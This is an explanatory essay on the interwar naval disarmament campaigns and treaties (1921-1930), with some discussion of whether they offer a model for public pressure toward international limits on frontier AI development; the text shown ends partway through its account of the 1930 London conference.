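# Interwar naval disarmament movements as a model for public pressure toward AI restraint

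## What were the interwar naval campaigns, and how could they be a model for AI?

The interwar naval disarmament movements were campaigns between the two world wars (1918 to 1939) that pressed governments to limit their navies. They were strongest in the United States and Britain, and formed part of a wider peace movement of women's, church, labour, student and internationalist groups. Campaigners usually spoke of disarmament, but they got naval limitation, meaning agreed caps on the number, size or guns of warships. Five powers signed such an agreement at Washington in 1922 and added to it at London in 1930. Its limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

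These campaigns are relevant to people who want governments to slow or stop work on the most advanced AI. They face a difficulty that the peace groups of 1921 would have recognised, which is that each builder fears that if it holds back, a rival will pull ahead. Governments did restrain naval building for a time, after large numbers of people had asked them to.

### The naval race after 1918

The race was in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were the largest and most expensive warships of the time. The United States had set out in 1916 to match the British fleet, and after the war its leaders talked of surpassing it. Japan was building its 8-8 fleet of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. Britain would once have outbuilt both, but the war had left it nearly bankrupt, according to the naval-history blog Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018).

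*The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history for the US Navy, describes a war-weary electorate that blamed the pre-war arms races for the war and disliked large peacetime military budgets. The American economy had also fallen into recession. President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 plan for more than fifty first-line ships was unpopular, and his successor, Warren Harding, saw a political advantage in arms limitation. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), by the historian Tadashi Nakatani for 1914-1918-online, describes the naval arms race as the immediate reason for the conference that Harding's government convened, and also lists the race's cost and public demand for disarmament. How much the 1921 campaign added to the other pressures is disputed.

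When the conference opened on 12 November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, surprised the delegates by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships for ten years. He offered to scrap thirty American ships, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan made cuts of their own. He also proposed to fix the American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 10:10:6.

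Japan had the most to object to. Its navy calculated that it needed 70 per cent of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy had made a similar calculation and wanted to limit Japan to 60 per cent. Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, overruled his own officers and accepted the lower figure in return for a ban on new American, British and Japanese fortifications across much of the Pacific. Britain gave up its naval lead for guaranteed equality with the United States, which was better than the third place it could expect from an unrestricted arms race.

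### What the treaty limited

The Washington Treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, set numerical limits on naval armament. The figures below for those limits and for ships kept come from the official British text, HM Stationery Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924). The figures for ships given up, which include ships never finished, come from arms-control scholar Michael Krepon's article *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

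| Power | Limit on replacement capital ships (tons) | Capital ships kept (tons) | Capital ships given up (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 525,850 | 771,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 558,950 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 301,320 | 415,000 |

Each of the three gave up more tonnage, built or planned, than it kept. France and Italy had limits of 175,000 tons each. Popular accounts often give these numbers imprecisely. Somogyi and Blanton round the larger limits to 500,000 and 300,000 tons, and the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives the ratio as 15:15:10, though the treaty's figures make it 15:15:9.

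No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Apart from listed exceptions, no signatory could start building one before 12 November 1931. The exceptions let Britain build two ships and let France and Italy start replacing old ones from 1927.

The treaty also listed by name the ships that each of the three main powers had to destroy. The American list has 28 ships for immediate scrapping, 13 of them unfinished. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, each navy had to remove the ships' guns, ammunition and fire-control gear, and within eighteen months it had to sink the ships or break them up, though it could keep one as a gunnery target. The powers promised to tell one another when they laid down a replacement and how large it was, but they set up no inspectorate.

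The treaty left one large gap. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but didn't limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a navy could have. Krepon argues that competition moved into heavy cruisers and submarines, and he calls the ten-year "naval holiday" a fiction. That seems too harsh for battleships, which the powers did scrap in large numbers, but he has a point about naval building as a whole.

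The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, when the five governments deposited their ratifications. It was to run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that until any one power gave two years' notice, which would end it for all five.

The later steps were these:

- 20 June to 4 August 1927: The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to limit the smaller warships and failed to agree. The dates are those of the U.S. Department of State's *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. France and Italy refused to take part.
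- 22 April 1930: All five powers signed the London Naval Treaty. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the halt on capital ships to the end of 1936, with an exception for France and Italy, and named nine more ships for disposal. It also set limits for smaller warships.
- 1932 to 1934: The World Disarmament Conference met at Geneva and produced no treaty. A British pacifist group presented a petition from 1,475 organisations asking Britain to disarm by example, as Arming All Sides' *No More War Movement* records.
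- 29 December 1934: Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Treaty. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, confirmed as US secretary of state that the notice had arrived that day. Japan's ambassador, Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that his government wanted the ratio system to stop.
- 15 January 1936: Japan's delegates walked out of a second London conference, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.
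- 31 December 1936: The limits of both treaties lapsed, as Time magazine had forecast when Japan gave notice. The United States, Britain and France had signed a weaker successor that year, without Japan.

### Frontier AI and the demands for restraint

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies do most of that work, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. They train a model by using specialised chips to adjust billions of its internal numbers until it performs well. The amount of computation used roughly indicates how capable the model will be. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

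AI restraint means any deliberate limit on building or releasing AI models. The mildest demand is for safety rules that let development continue under government regulation or licensing. A stronger demand is for a pause in developing more capable models. Some campaigners want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at most or all mental tasks. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including AI researchers and other well-known people, signed a call for such a ban, to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

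That wording shows how little a long pause differs from a ban with conditions. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher (2025) described his proposed treaty as a way both to pause AI development and to stop superintelligence. Under the version he later published with co-authors, the halt could last for decades. Fear of catastrophe motivates the strongest demands. Scher and his co-authors write that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent.

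### How AI writers have used the naval treaty

Most writers looking for a precedent for AI agreements turn to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of these comparisons, lists four arms-control treaties as examples of those that researchers on military AI draw on. Two cover nuclear missiles and warheads, one covers chemical weapons and one covers biological weapons, and all date from 1972 or later. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft for a worldwide moratorium on training AI models with more than a set amount of computation, also borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

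*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) makes the fullest use of the naval treaty. This draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants superintelligence development halted, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as many, so the cap is below what states already have. The draft cites the Washington Treaty as a precedent for such a cap because it made the naval powers scrap existing ships. It also cites the treaty, which named the ships to be scrapped, as a precedent for inventories. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all large clusters of AI chips, much as the 1922 powers listed their fleets. For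 inspections, the draft has to draw on nuclear and chemical treaties instead.

Finke examines how an agreement should end. He compares the exit clauses of eight sets of agreements and counts the Washington Treaty as relevant because it put numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist. He proposes a five-year limit on computation, during which a new body would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Parties could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. If no state outside the agreement could build frontier AI, he would drop the right to withdraw, partly because of the naval treaty's "relative success". Japan gave notice less than thirteen years after signing that treaty, not at the end of a "24-year period" as Finke writes.

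A tonnage cap on battleships left navies free to compete in cruisers, and a cap on computation would similarly leave companies free to compete in better training methods and data. Both papers come close to drawing this parallel. Finke accepts that AI would go on improving under a cap. Scher and his co-authors see the same problem and propose restricting research as well, which is far more intrusive to police than the size of ships.

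All of this concerns the treaty's text, and hardly any AI writer has compared the movement behind it with today's campaigns for AI restraint. The most relevant work is general studies of protest. David Cortright, who draws on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s and the opposition to the Iraq war, concludes that peace movements can shape policy if they build large coalitions, choose their strategy well, tell a unifying story and keep up the pressure. It is unclear whether the same conditions apply to campaigns about a commercial technology.

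### From opinion to agreement

To treat the naval movements as a model is to assume that public feeling can travel all the way to an international agreement. Spelled out, the assumption has five parts:

1. Many people favour restraint.
2. Enough of them care about it strongly.
3. They can influence a decision that officials must take.
4. The government acts.
5. Rival states agree.

People can favour restraint on AI without caring much about it. Political scientists use "salience" for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. Someone may tell a pollster that AI should slow down and then vote based on food prices. Finke finds public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, though he notes that data from most other countries are sparse. Scher and his co-authors state flatly that the political will for their proposed agreement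 does not yet exist. Both can be right if support is wide but salience is low.

However much people care about an issue, they need a decision they can influence. Battleships gave them an obvious one, because a navy couldn't build any until the legislature voted to fund them. Elected members had to cast that vote in public and then face the voters. Frontier AI has no equally regular moment of decision, so campaigners have to create one, for instance by getting a bill introduced.

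Sceptics of AI restraint direct most of their criticism at the idea that rivals would agree to it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* raises the question of whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was complying, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. Finke reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, speaking at the World Economic Forum in 2026, both favoured a slower pace but also doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

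Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, go further and argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would hold American firms to the rules. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War. But the victors imposed Versailles on a defeated enemy, whereas Japan negotiated the Washington Treaty, gained something in return for signing, and left by giving the notice that the treaty required. Its departure still ended the limits for everyone. The naval model therefore also depended on the Japanese government continuing to want the agreement, whatever voters in America and Britain felt.

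## Did public pressure bring about the Washington Conference of 1921?

The best evidence for the naval model comes from the year before the Washington Conference opened. Wilson had refused to consider such a conference in 1919 and 1920, according to *Peace and Disarmament*, a history of interwar naval arms control (Fanning, 1994). In December 1920, the newly elected Harding called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine". Eleven months later, after Congress and many campaigners had asked him to hold a conference, he welcomed the delegates to Washington. Records from the time show the order of events fairly clearly, but historians disagree about how much of the result the campaign explains.

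### From Borah's resolution to the invitations

William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho, had fought to keep the United States out of the League of Nations. President Wilson had warned that a country outside the League would have to arm heavily, and Borah wanted to prove him wrong, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. In December 1920 Borah introduced a resolution calling for an agreement with Britain and Japan to reduce naval building over the next five years. The historian Thomas Buckley, who contributed a chapter to Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, puts the proposed cut at 50 per cent.

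The Senate Foreign Relations Committee weakened the resolution in January. In its version, the president was to seek a treaty for whatever cuts the three governments could agree on. A Washington correspondent, whose dispatch the Christchurch Press reprinted in *Disarmament* (1921), thought this had deprived the proposal of "all vitality". A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where a strong minority opposed any interference with naval building until the American fleet at least equalled the British one. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who favoured a big navy, told the committee to wait until Harding took office, and was ready to vote against the resolution if it reached the full Senate sooner.

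The Women's Committee for World Disarmament began work in March 1921, seven months after American women won the vote nationally. According to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Women's Committee for World Disarmament Collected Records*, Emma Wold chaired it and its purpose was "to direct the political power of the public upon the President and Congress". It wanted an international conference, and it wanted Congress to vote less money for the armed forces.

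On Easter Sunday, 27 March, the committee held mass meetings in fifteen states. Florence Kelley, who presided in Washington, called them a "spontaneous uprising of women on the first Easter on which they have had power". "Spontaneous" was an exaggeration, since the committee had coordinated the meetings, but women did have power, because no member of Congress yet knew how they would vote if he ignored them.

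The Washington meeting adopted a resolution asking Harding to call a conference. Much of the speaking was about money, according to a contemporary newspaper report, *Harding Asked to Call Powers to Conference*. Representative James Frear of Wisconsin complained that the version of the naval bill that reached the Senate under Wilson would have cost every American family $25. He also predicted that until Congress passed a naval bill, newspapers would keep warning of Japanese plans to capture Hawaii. Borah said that the weight of armaments was breaking the ties between peoples and their governments. By his count, five powers had spent over $16 billion on their armed forces in 1920, $2 billion more than in the fourteen years from 1900 to 1914.

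Few of the speakers wanted the United States to disarm alone. William Jennings Bryan, three times a candidate for president, sent a telegram favouring disarmament by agreement if possible and by example if necessary. Borah answered that only an agreement with the other naval powers would work. The speaker for the American Federation of Labor, the main trade union body, said that the country could not disarm while others stayed armed.

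Congress was unmoved at first. In April the House of Representatives debated a $396 million bill to fund the navy for the coming year, voted down every disarmament proposal, and then passed the bill by 217 votes to 15, according to the Evening Post's *U.S. Appropriations* (1921). Frank Mondell, the Republican leader in the House, advised against any move until other countries were certain not to misunderstand American motives, and indicated that he was giving Harding's views.

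Borah then proposed his demand as an amendment to the same bill in the Senate, tying the navy's funding to the call for a conference. The Senate's naval committee rejected it on 4 May, citing the president's wishes, according to *President Will Not Be Embarrassed by the House* (2021), a post on JFK+50, a personal blog that retells old news stories. Borah and a Democrat, William King, attacked the bill on the Senate floor and gained allies. The New Zealand Herald's *Obstruction in Senate* shows that the Senate had not voted on any provision by 16 May.

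The Senate adopted Borah's amendment unanimously before the end of the month. On 30 May, a British member of parliament asked the prime minister, David Lloyd George, to consider a similar resolution and to stop spending on new warships in the meantime (Hansard, 1921). Lloyd George replied that he had noticed the Senate's action but had not yet received an invitation.

Harding took about a month longer to give way. JFK+50's *President Harding Opposed to Borah Proposal* (2021) reports that Mondell confirmed Harding's opposition to the amendment after meeting with him on 27 May. By 6 June Harding's allies had changed their approach, and the House foreign affairs committee offered a substitute that endorsed his own "declared purpose" of calling a conference, as *Joint Resolution Reported to House Displaces Borah Amendment* describes. Every Republican on the committee voted for it, while the Democrats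 opposed it or abstained. From then on the argument was about who would get credit for the conference and how broad its scope would be.

The Star (Christchurch)'s *United States Navy* (1921) reported that on 16 June the senators walked out of talks with the House over the bill. At the end of the month Harding wrote to Mondell that he cared far more about a favourable attitude in Congress than about "the form of the expression". The House then accepted Borah's amendment by 330 votes to 4. The adopted text still provided for annual reductions over five years, but it dropped the 50 per cent figure and left the governments to agree on the size of the reductions.

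The House's two votes, 217 to 15 in April and 330 to 4 in June, are weak evidence that the public had converted its representatives, because the June vote came only after Harding had told his party that he no longer minded. The Senate's unanimous vote is better evidence of pressure, because it came while the president's spokesman in the House was still resisting. Congress also kept funding the navy. The Senate approved the final bill by 43 votes to 7 on 6 July, according to Voteview's *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 72*, and it became law on 12 July.

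Harding didn't wait for that. On 8 July the State Department informally asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would attend a conference on limiting armaments, according to the American delegation's report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*. The same day, the American ambassador in London cabled that the British were proposing a conference on the Pacific and the Far East. The summary of his cable in the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers* shows that he wanted an immediate answer because the British government faced a question in the House of Commons. He suggested that Harding announce a wider conference covering both subjects. Harding did so, and formal invitations followed in August.

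### How Hughes handled the public

Once the conference was certain, Harding's government had to manage people's hopes for it. Ida Tarbell, a journalist who covered the conference, wrote in *Peacemakers—Blessed and Otherwise* (1922) that people all around her expected it to end war. Their confidence "alarmed" the conference's organizers, who had meant only to limit armaments.

Elihu Root, a former secretary of state and one of the American delegates, suggested a committee to monitor and influence public opinion. Hughes had Harding appoint one. The American Advisory Committee included politicians, defence officials and four women, but almost no members from the peace groups. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, was also a member, with the job of keeping the politicians in line. The National Council for the Limitation of Armaments and the Foreign Policy Association, both campaigning bodies,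 later complained that the committee would not listen to dissent. Fanning concludes that it served Hughes well by drawing criticism away from him and keeping the peace groups from interfering. In a speech later printed by the U.S. Naval Institute, one committee member complained that the delegation had relied on its advisers "only to a small extent".

A subcommittee collected letters and telegrams from the public and reported on them. On 5 December, the pacifist group American Union Against Militarism (1921) sent the social reformer Jane Addams a postcard with the address to write to and a list of requests. These were that Hughes keep all his proposed cuts and that the conference abolish submarines and outlaw poison gas. The mail is therefore evidence of how well the campaigners had organised at least as much as of what the wider public felt. The senders also had no way of knowing whether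 the delegates read the subcommittee's reports.

Other supporters mostly offered to help the government rather than criticize it. The General Committee on the Limitation of Armament promised in its *Declaration and Membership* to focus public opinion "in fullest harmony with the call of the President". Students from forty eastern colleges met in October to back the conference, according to the Princeton Alumni Weekly. According to The Washington Herald's *Parade of 500 Women Climax of Peace Plea* (1921), Addams led 500 women with torches and banners past the White House on 11 December to the building where the conference committees met.

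Hughes used public feeling better than the campaigners did, starting with his opening speech. The General Board, senior officers who advised on ships, had wanted to finish the wartime building programme and match Britain at 820,000 tons of capital ships. Hughes rejected this plan and prepared his own offer in secret with a few trusted advisers. The historian Ernest May, in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, writes that the proposal and its instant popularity left the admirals at the conference powerless. Buckley thinks that by seizing the initiative in public, Hughes made it difficult but not impossible for Britain and Japan to refuse outright.

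For Harding, the bold public offer that did most to satisfy the disarmament movement was also a way to get a bigger fleet if the talks failed. Lodge dined with him while the delegation was preparing its plan and found that he still felt "very strongly about having our six battle cruisers built". Lodge himself didn't believe for a moment that Britain or Japan would accept the offer. If they refused, they would be blamed, and the president could go back to Congress for money to build. A month before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist much the same in rougher language, saying the Americans would be patient at first and would race if the others refused.

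Reporters had unusual access to the conference. Raza (2022), in *Reporting the Battle for Peace*, an undergraduate thesis that draws on the papers of the American delegation, counts seven open sessions out of 59, and reporters received transcripts of the larger closed sessions soon after they ended. At the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, a limited number of reporters had watched the open sessions from an adjacent room, most of them standing. Harding owned and edited a newspaper, and he and Hughes used press coverage as a tool of diplomacy. In March 1922 Hughes said his hardest task had been to keep the proper contact with public opinion without arousing suspicion or giving away secrets.

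Public opinion also affected some decisions inside the conference. Raza cites the diary of Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, who attributed to it both the form of the Four-Power Treaty on the Pacific and the refusal of a British request to adjust the tonnage ratio. But appeals to the public did not always work. The British tried to rouse Americans against the submarine but failed to get it abolished. Hughes appealed to the same public in defence of keeping submarines within limits, but the conference could not agree on limits because France insisted on 90,000 tons.

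Harding took the treaties to the Senate in February 1922 and told the senators that the naval one was "in accordance with your expressed wish". Borah's amendment made that true, though Harding also had reason to flatter them, since the Senate had rejected Wilson's treaty two years earlier. The Four-Power Treaty was harder to pass because Borah and others suspected that it hid an alliance. The Senate approved it by 67 to 27, with only four more votes than it needed. Westcott counts twelve Democrats among the supporters and 31 rejected amendments and reservations in a summary from the time, *Notes on International Affairs from March 5 to April 5*.

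The Senate approved the naval treaty on 29 March by 74 votes to 1. Lodge steered the treaty through, though fourteen months earlier he had been prepared to vote against Borah's resolution. The Senate committee held no hearings, so the naval officers who opposed the treaty never testified. Buckley calls what debate there was "shallow, cursory, and largely uninformed". Borah said he was thankful for the limits but warned against treating the work as finished.

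### The other reasons for a treaty

Someone who doubts that public pressure mattered can explain most of this in other ways, beginning with cost. In the autumn of 1921, 15 of the 16 American capital ships that Congress had authorised in 1916 were still unfinished. Some were 4 per cent complete and others 86 per cent. Buckley sets out five courses that Harding could have taken:

- Finish the ships, fortify the American islands in the Pacific and match whatever the others built.
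- Finish the ships but build no supporting vessels or bases.
- Stop building without any treaty.
- Finish some of the ships and join Britain and Japan in dividing Asia into spheres of influence.
- Stop building, in return for British and Japanese limits and an end to the alliance between those two countries.

Buckley thinks that neither Congress nor the public would have paid for the first of these, and he sees no sign that they would have supported the second. Joining the alliance would have met the same resistance as joining the League had. If the United States alone had stopped building ships, Britain and Japan would have been free to keep building. That left the bargain Harding chose, in which he gave up ships he might never have got the money for in return for limits on everyone else's.

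Buckley also argues that the peace movement gets too much credit. He accepts that pacifist agitation peaked in 1921, but says most Americans cared more about lower taxes than about preventing war. Tarbell had a similar worry at the time. She disliked seeing arms limitation first on the agenda, ahead of the disputes that caused the arming, and asked whether the conference was to be "a kind of glorified international committee on tax reduction". Fanning reports that most business leaders came to support disarmament in the hope of tax relief, and that the heads of large steel companies approved of the government's course even though warships used a great deal of steel.

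Buckley's argument weakens the case that pacifists brought about the conference more than the case that public pressure did. In 1921, voters who wanted lower taxes and voters who wanted no more wars were asking Congress for the same thing, and the speakers at the Easter meetings appealed to both. The postwar slump strengthened the tax argument. The two groups probably cannot be separated now, since polling did not exist then.

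The slump was severe in Britain and Japan too, and both had less money to begin with. Economic output fell by 9.7 per cent in Britain in 1921 and by an estimated 8 per cent or more in Japan, according to The National Interest. Lloyd George "would pawn his shirt" to prevent American naval supremacy, but he also feared racing against "the greatest resources in the world", and the owners of the big conservative newspapers were attacking him for wasting money on battleships. Japan's naval budget had risen from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending. Katō, the navy minister, had pushed for the larger fleet himself, but he admitted that the country could not go on at that pace.

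Peace campaigners had little influence on the British decision. Fanning finds no strong public desire for disarmament in Britain, where peace groups concentrated on the League of Nations and newspapers wanted lower government spending. In Japan, the politician Ozaki Yukio campaigned for naval talks in the press and in parliament. He persuaded some colleagues, but the public still favoured a strong navy.

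Money is a better explanation for why Britain and Japan accepted an offer than for why the United States made one, because, as Fanning points out, the Americans could afford the naval race. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, accept that domestic pressure helped create the conditions for a treaty in all three countries, but they give most of the credit to American power and leadership. British and Japanese leaders settled because they expected to lose a race. Austen Chamberlain, the British finance minister, thought there was little doubt that the Americans "would outstrip us".

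Their argument is hard to reconcile with Buckley's, because London and Tokyo were making concessions to avoid a fleet that Congress might well have refused to pay for. If they had been sure Congress would refuse, they would have had less reason to bargain. The American campaign could therefore have weakened Hughes's bargaining position while pushing him to negotiate. It probably didn't, since the ships were already under construction and Congress had just passed another naval bill.

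The Anglo-Japanese alliance of 1902, which was due for renewal in 1921, is the best alternative explanation for the conference's timing. The American government saw the alliance as cover for Japanese expansion in Asia. Canada feared being caught in a quarrel between Japan and the United States, and pressed Britain to let the alliance lapse. Leaders from across the British Empire met in London that June and July to discuss the renewal, among other things. Lord Lee, the civilian head of the British navy, had already hinted to Washington that time was short, because a new alliance would make disarmament harder. Harding's government therefore had good reason to call a conference that summer even without marches or petitions.

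Harding's personal ambitions also played a part. During the 1920 election he had suggested that a loose association of nations might meet from time to time, and he thought disarmament would suit its first meeting. Raza, who cites Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) among other histories, lists Harding's aims as hosting the talks so he could set the terms, succeeding where Wilson had failed, bringing stability to the Far East and getting ahead of Borah. The U.S. Naval Institute's account also treats domestic political advantage as the main motive, especially for Harding. But this explanation still depends on public pressure, because Harding had no reason to get ahead of Borah unless many people agreed with Borah.

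### Whether, when and on what terms

Accounts of the conference differ on how much the public campaign mattered. According to The National Interest, Congress forced Harding to act. In the U.S. Naval Institute's account, he resisted, wavered as popular support grew and then gave in. In Buckley's, Congress only urged him towards something he already vaguely wanted. Fanning notes that realist scholars, who explain foreign policy by the balance of power between states, have tended to play down public opinion, but he thinks more recent research shows that it does matter. Part of the disagreement disappears when one asks separately whether public opinion caused the conference, hastened it or affected its terms.

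A conference on the Pacific would probably have met without any campaign, because the Anglo-Japanese alliance was expiring and Britain was proposing a conference. But it would have been much less likely to deal with battleships. Lloyd George had little interest in disarmament, Japan's government was slow to take it up, and Harding had spent the winter asking for a bigger navy. Borah proposed limiting fleets, and support in the Senate and the country kept his proposal alive through the spring. This makes a good case that public pressure put naval limitation on the agenda, though not a conclusive one, since Harding's remarks during the election show that he might have come to it later by himself.

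The evidence is strongest on timing. In January Lodge wanted to wait, and in April Harding, through Mondell, was still advising against any action. By early June the president's declared purpose was to call a conference, and by 8 July he was sounding out the powers. The Anglo-Japanese alliance had been due for renewal throughout those months, so it cannot explain the change by itself. The changes at home were the deadlock over the naval bill and the Senate's unanimous vote. The alliance does help explain why Hughes then moved within days, and why the subject widened to include the Far East. A delay could have mattered a great deal, because Hughes would have had less to trade if Britain and Japan had renewed their alliance first or if the American ships had been finished.

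Public opinion had a general effect on the terms, and the peace groups had a small one. Hughes gave up the navy's plan and proposed deeper cuts partly because he realised that the public would not approve large spending on arms. Specific terms, such as the ban on new Pacific fortifications and the lack of a limit on submarines, came from Japanese and French demands. Of the three requests on the December postcard, the delegates largely met the first, since most of Hughes's cuts survived. They refused to abolish submarines, but they signed a separate treaty that banned poison gas and restricted submarine attacks on merchant ships. The US Senate approved that treaty without a dissenting vote, but France never ratified it and it never took effect.

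## Why did later naval campaigns have mixed results?

After 1922, peace groups tried several more times to limit navies, and on the whole they did worse. One conference collapsed, though another produced a treaty. Protesters got an American shipbuilding bill cut by more than two-thirds, but the reduced bill still passed. The two largest campaigns, a wave of petitions in 1931 and 1932 and an unofficial British vote in 1934 and 1935, led to no new limits.

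### Geneva, 1927

The Washington Treaty had left navies free to build as many cruisers as they liked. These ships were smaller and faster than battleships, and they scouted for the fleet and protected or raided merchant shipping. By the mid-1920s Britain and Japan were building cruisers of the maximum size the treaty allowed, and the US navy wanted to do the same.

Another conference had plenty of support in the United States. President Calvin Coolidge, who had succeeded Harding in 1923, disliked spending money and believed that an arms race had caused the world war. Fanning describes constituents flooding Congress with letters in praise of peace. From 1922, the House of Representatives attached to every naval building bill a clause inviting the president to call a conference.

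Coolidge called a naval conference, and it broke down over cruiser guns. The American navy had few bases in the Pacific, so it wanted 10,000-ton cruisers with eight-inch guns that could cross the ocean and fight. The British wanted many smaller ships to guard the empire's trade routes. They also conceded at some meetings that the Americans could have a cruiser fleet equal to their own, and denied it at others. The Americans asked the British and Japanese to work out a compromise, then rejected it.

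Hall (1990), in *Anglo-American Relations and Naval Policy, 1919-1930*, treats the quarrel as a struggle between a declining power and a rising one. Naval strength determined who could impose or break a wartime blockade, and Britain's blockade during the First World War had obstructed American shipping. Letters praising peace did not help the delegates solve that problem.

The governments had also prepared badly. According to a writer in the Virginia Quarterly Review who favoured a stronger navy, Vice President Charles Dawes blamed the outcome on nobody having compared views in advance. The writer also thought that Hugh Gibson, the diplomat who led the American delegation, lacked the prestige that had let Hughes control the admirals in 1921. Fanning finds that Frank Kellogg, the secretary of state, deferred to the navy.

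By then the campaigners had lost much of their business support. In 1921 many business leaders had backed disarmament because they hoped it would lower taxes, but in 1926 the Treasury cut taxes without any new treaty. Fanning finds that most business groups had turned against disarmament by 1927, and that many of them now valued the navy for protecting overseas trade.

### The cruiser bill of 1928–29

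The failure at Geneva emboldened the navy's General Board, which asked for 71 new ships at a cost of $725 million, including 25 heavy cruisers, 32 submarines and five aircraft carriers. Coolidge backed the plan, the largest American building programme since 1916.

Peace groups could now lobby Congress over a specific vote. The Federal Council of Churches asked each of its city federations to send a hundred telegrams from leading citizens. The National Council for the Prevention of War hired two experienced lobbyists, one of whom had worked for the Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned against alcohol. Others testified before the House Naval Affairs Committee. After eight weeks its chairman, Fred Britten, withdrew the bill. A few weeks later the navy submitted a new request for 15 heavy cruisers and one carrier, costing $224 million.

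When another congressman asked Britten whether the peace groups had caused the cut, he avoided a direct answer but said that the new bill followed considerable opposition from "so-called peace societies" and from groups he called communist. Britten despised these groups, so even his partial admission is better evidence of their influence than their own claims. Fanning concludes that they probably helped force the navy to reconsider. An article in the Virginia Quarterly Review suggested that the navy's advisers had expected Congress to trim whatever they asked for. If so, the request for 71 ships was partly a bargaining position, and the cut to 16 makes the protest look more powerful than it was.

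The British government put off two cruisers from its 1927 programme and cancelled a heavy cruiser from the next one, partly to save money and possibly, Fanning thinks, to restrain the American bill.

The smaller bill passed the House anyway. Charles Abernathy of North Carolina told his colleagues that he would have voted against new ships before the Geneva conference failed. In the summer of 1928, news leaked of a private Anglo-French formula for the next round of talks. It would have limited the heavy cruisers that the Americans wanted but not the lighter ones that suited Britain. Oswald Garrison Villard, the pacifist editor of The Nation, wrote to the British Labour leader Ramsay MacDonald that everyone in Washington expected the bill to pass "just to give the Britishers what's coming to them". The Senate passed the bill in February 1929.

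People disagreed about why the campaign had failed to stop it. Dorothy Detzer, who lobbied for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, blamed the peace groups' quarrels over tactics. She also thought the churches had run out of time because they had just finished campaigning for the Kellogg-Briand Pact, a 1928 treaty in which governments renounced war. Fanning thinks she underestimated how much Geneva and the Anglo-French formula had angered Coolidge and leading members of Congress.

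The Virginia Quarterly Review article blamed the peace lobby itself, arguing that pacifists and a miserly president had weakened the navy so much that they provoked the agitation for more ships. This may be partly right, but Fanning's explanation fits the debate better, since members who changed sides gave Geneva as their reason.

### London, 1930

Changes of government in 1929 did more for naval limitation than any campaign of the period. Herbert Hoover, a Quaker who distrusted military solutions, became president in March, and MacDonald, who also wanted disarmament, became prime minister that spring. Their governments agreed that civilians should run the negotiations this time. In October MacDonald spent about a week with Hoover in the United States and brought no military advisers. By the time the London conference opened in January 1930, Britain had reduced its demand from 70 cruisers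 to 50 and accepted equality with the United States. At the conference, the Americans settled for 18 heavy cruisers instead of 21.

Most American naval officers had not changed their minds. Hoover's technical adviser, Admiral William Pratt, believed that a new quick-firing six-inch gun would make lighter cruisers good enough. One of his opponents estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of the navy's officers disagreed with him. The General Board persuaded Hoover to appoint another adviser, Admiral Hilary Jones, who firmly believed in heavy cruisers. After the delegation accepted the lower number, Jones, who had ulcers, filed a minority report and sailed home.

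The campaign around the conference was small but vocal. The National Council for the Prevention of War sent a pamphlet to 2,400 daily newspapers, libraries, governors and members of Congress. Detzer wrote to Hoover every day, until a State Department official asked how long she meant to continue, because the replies were occupying every typist in the pool. Some 1,200 people signed a petition that called for arms reduction and opposed the delegation's plan for a new American battleship. The Americans gave up the battleship, but according to Fanning they did so to get a deal with Britain.

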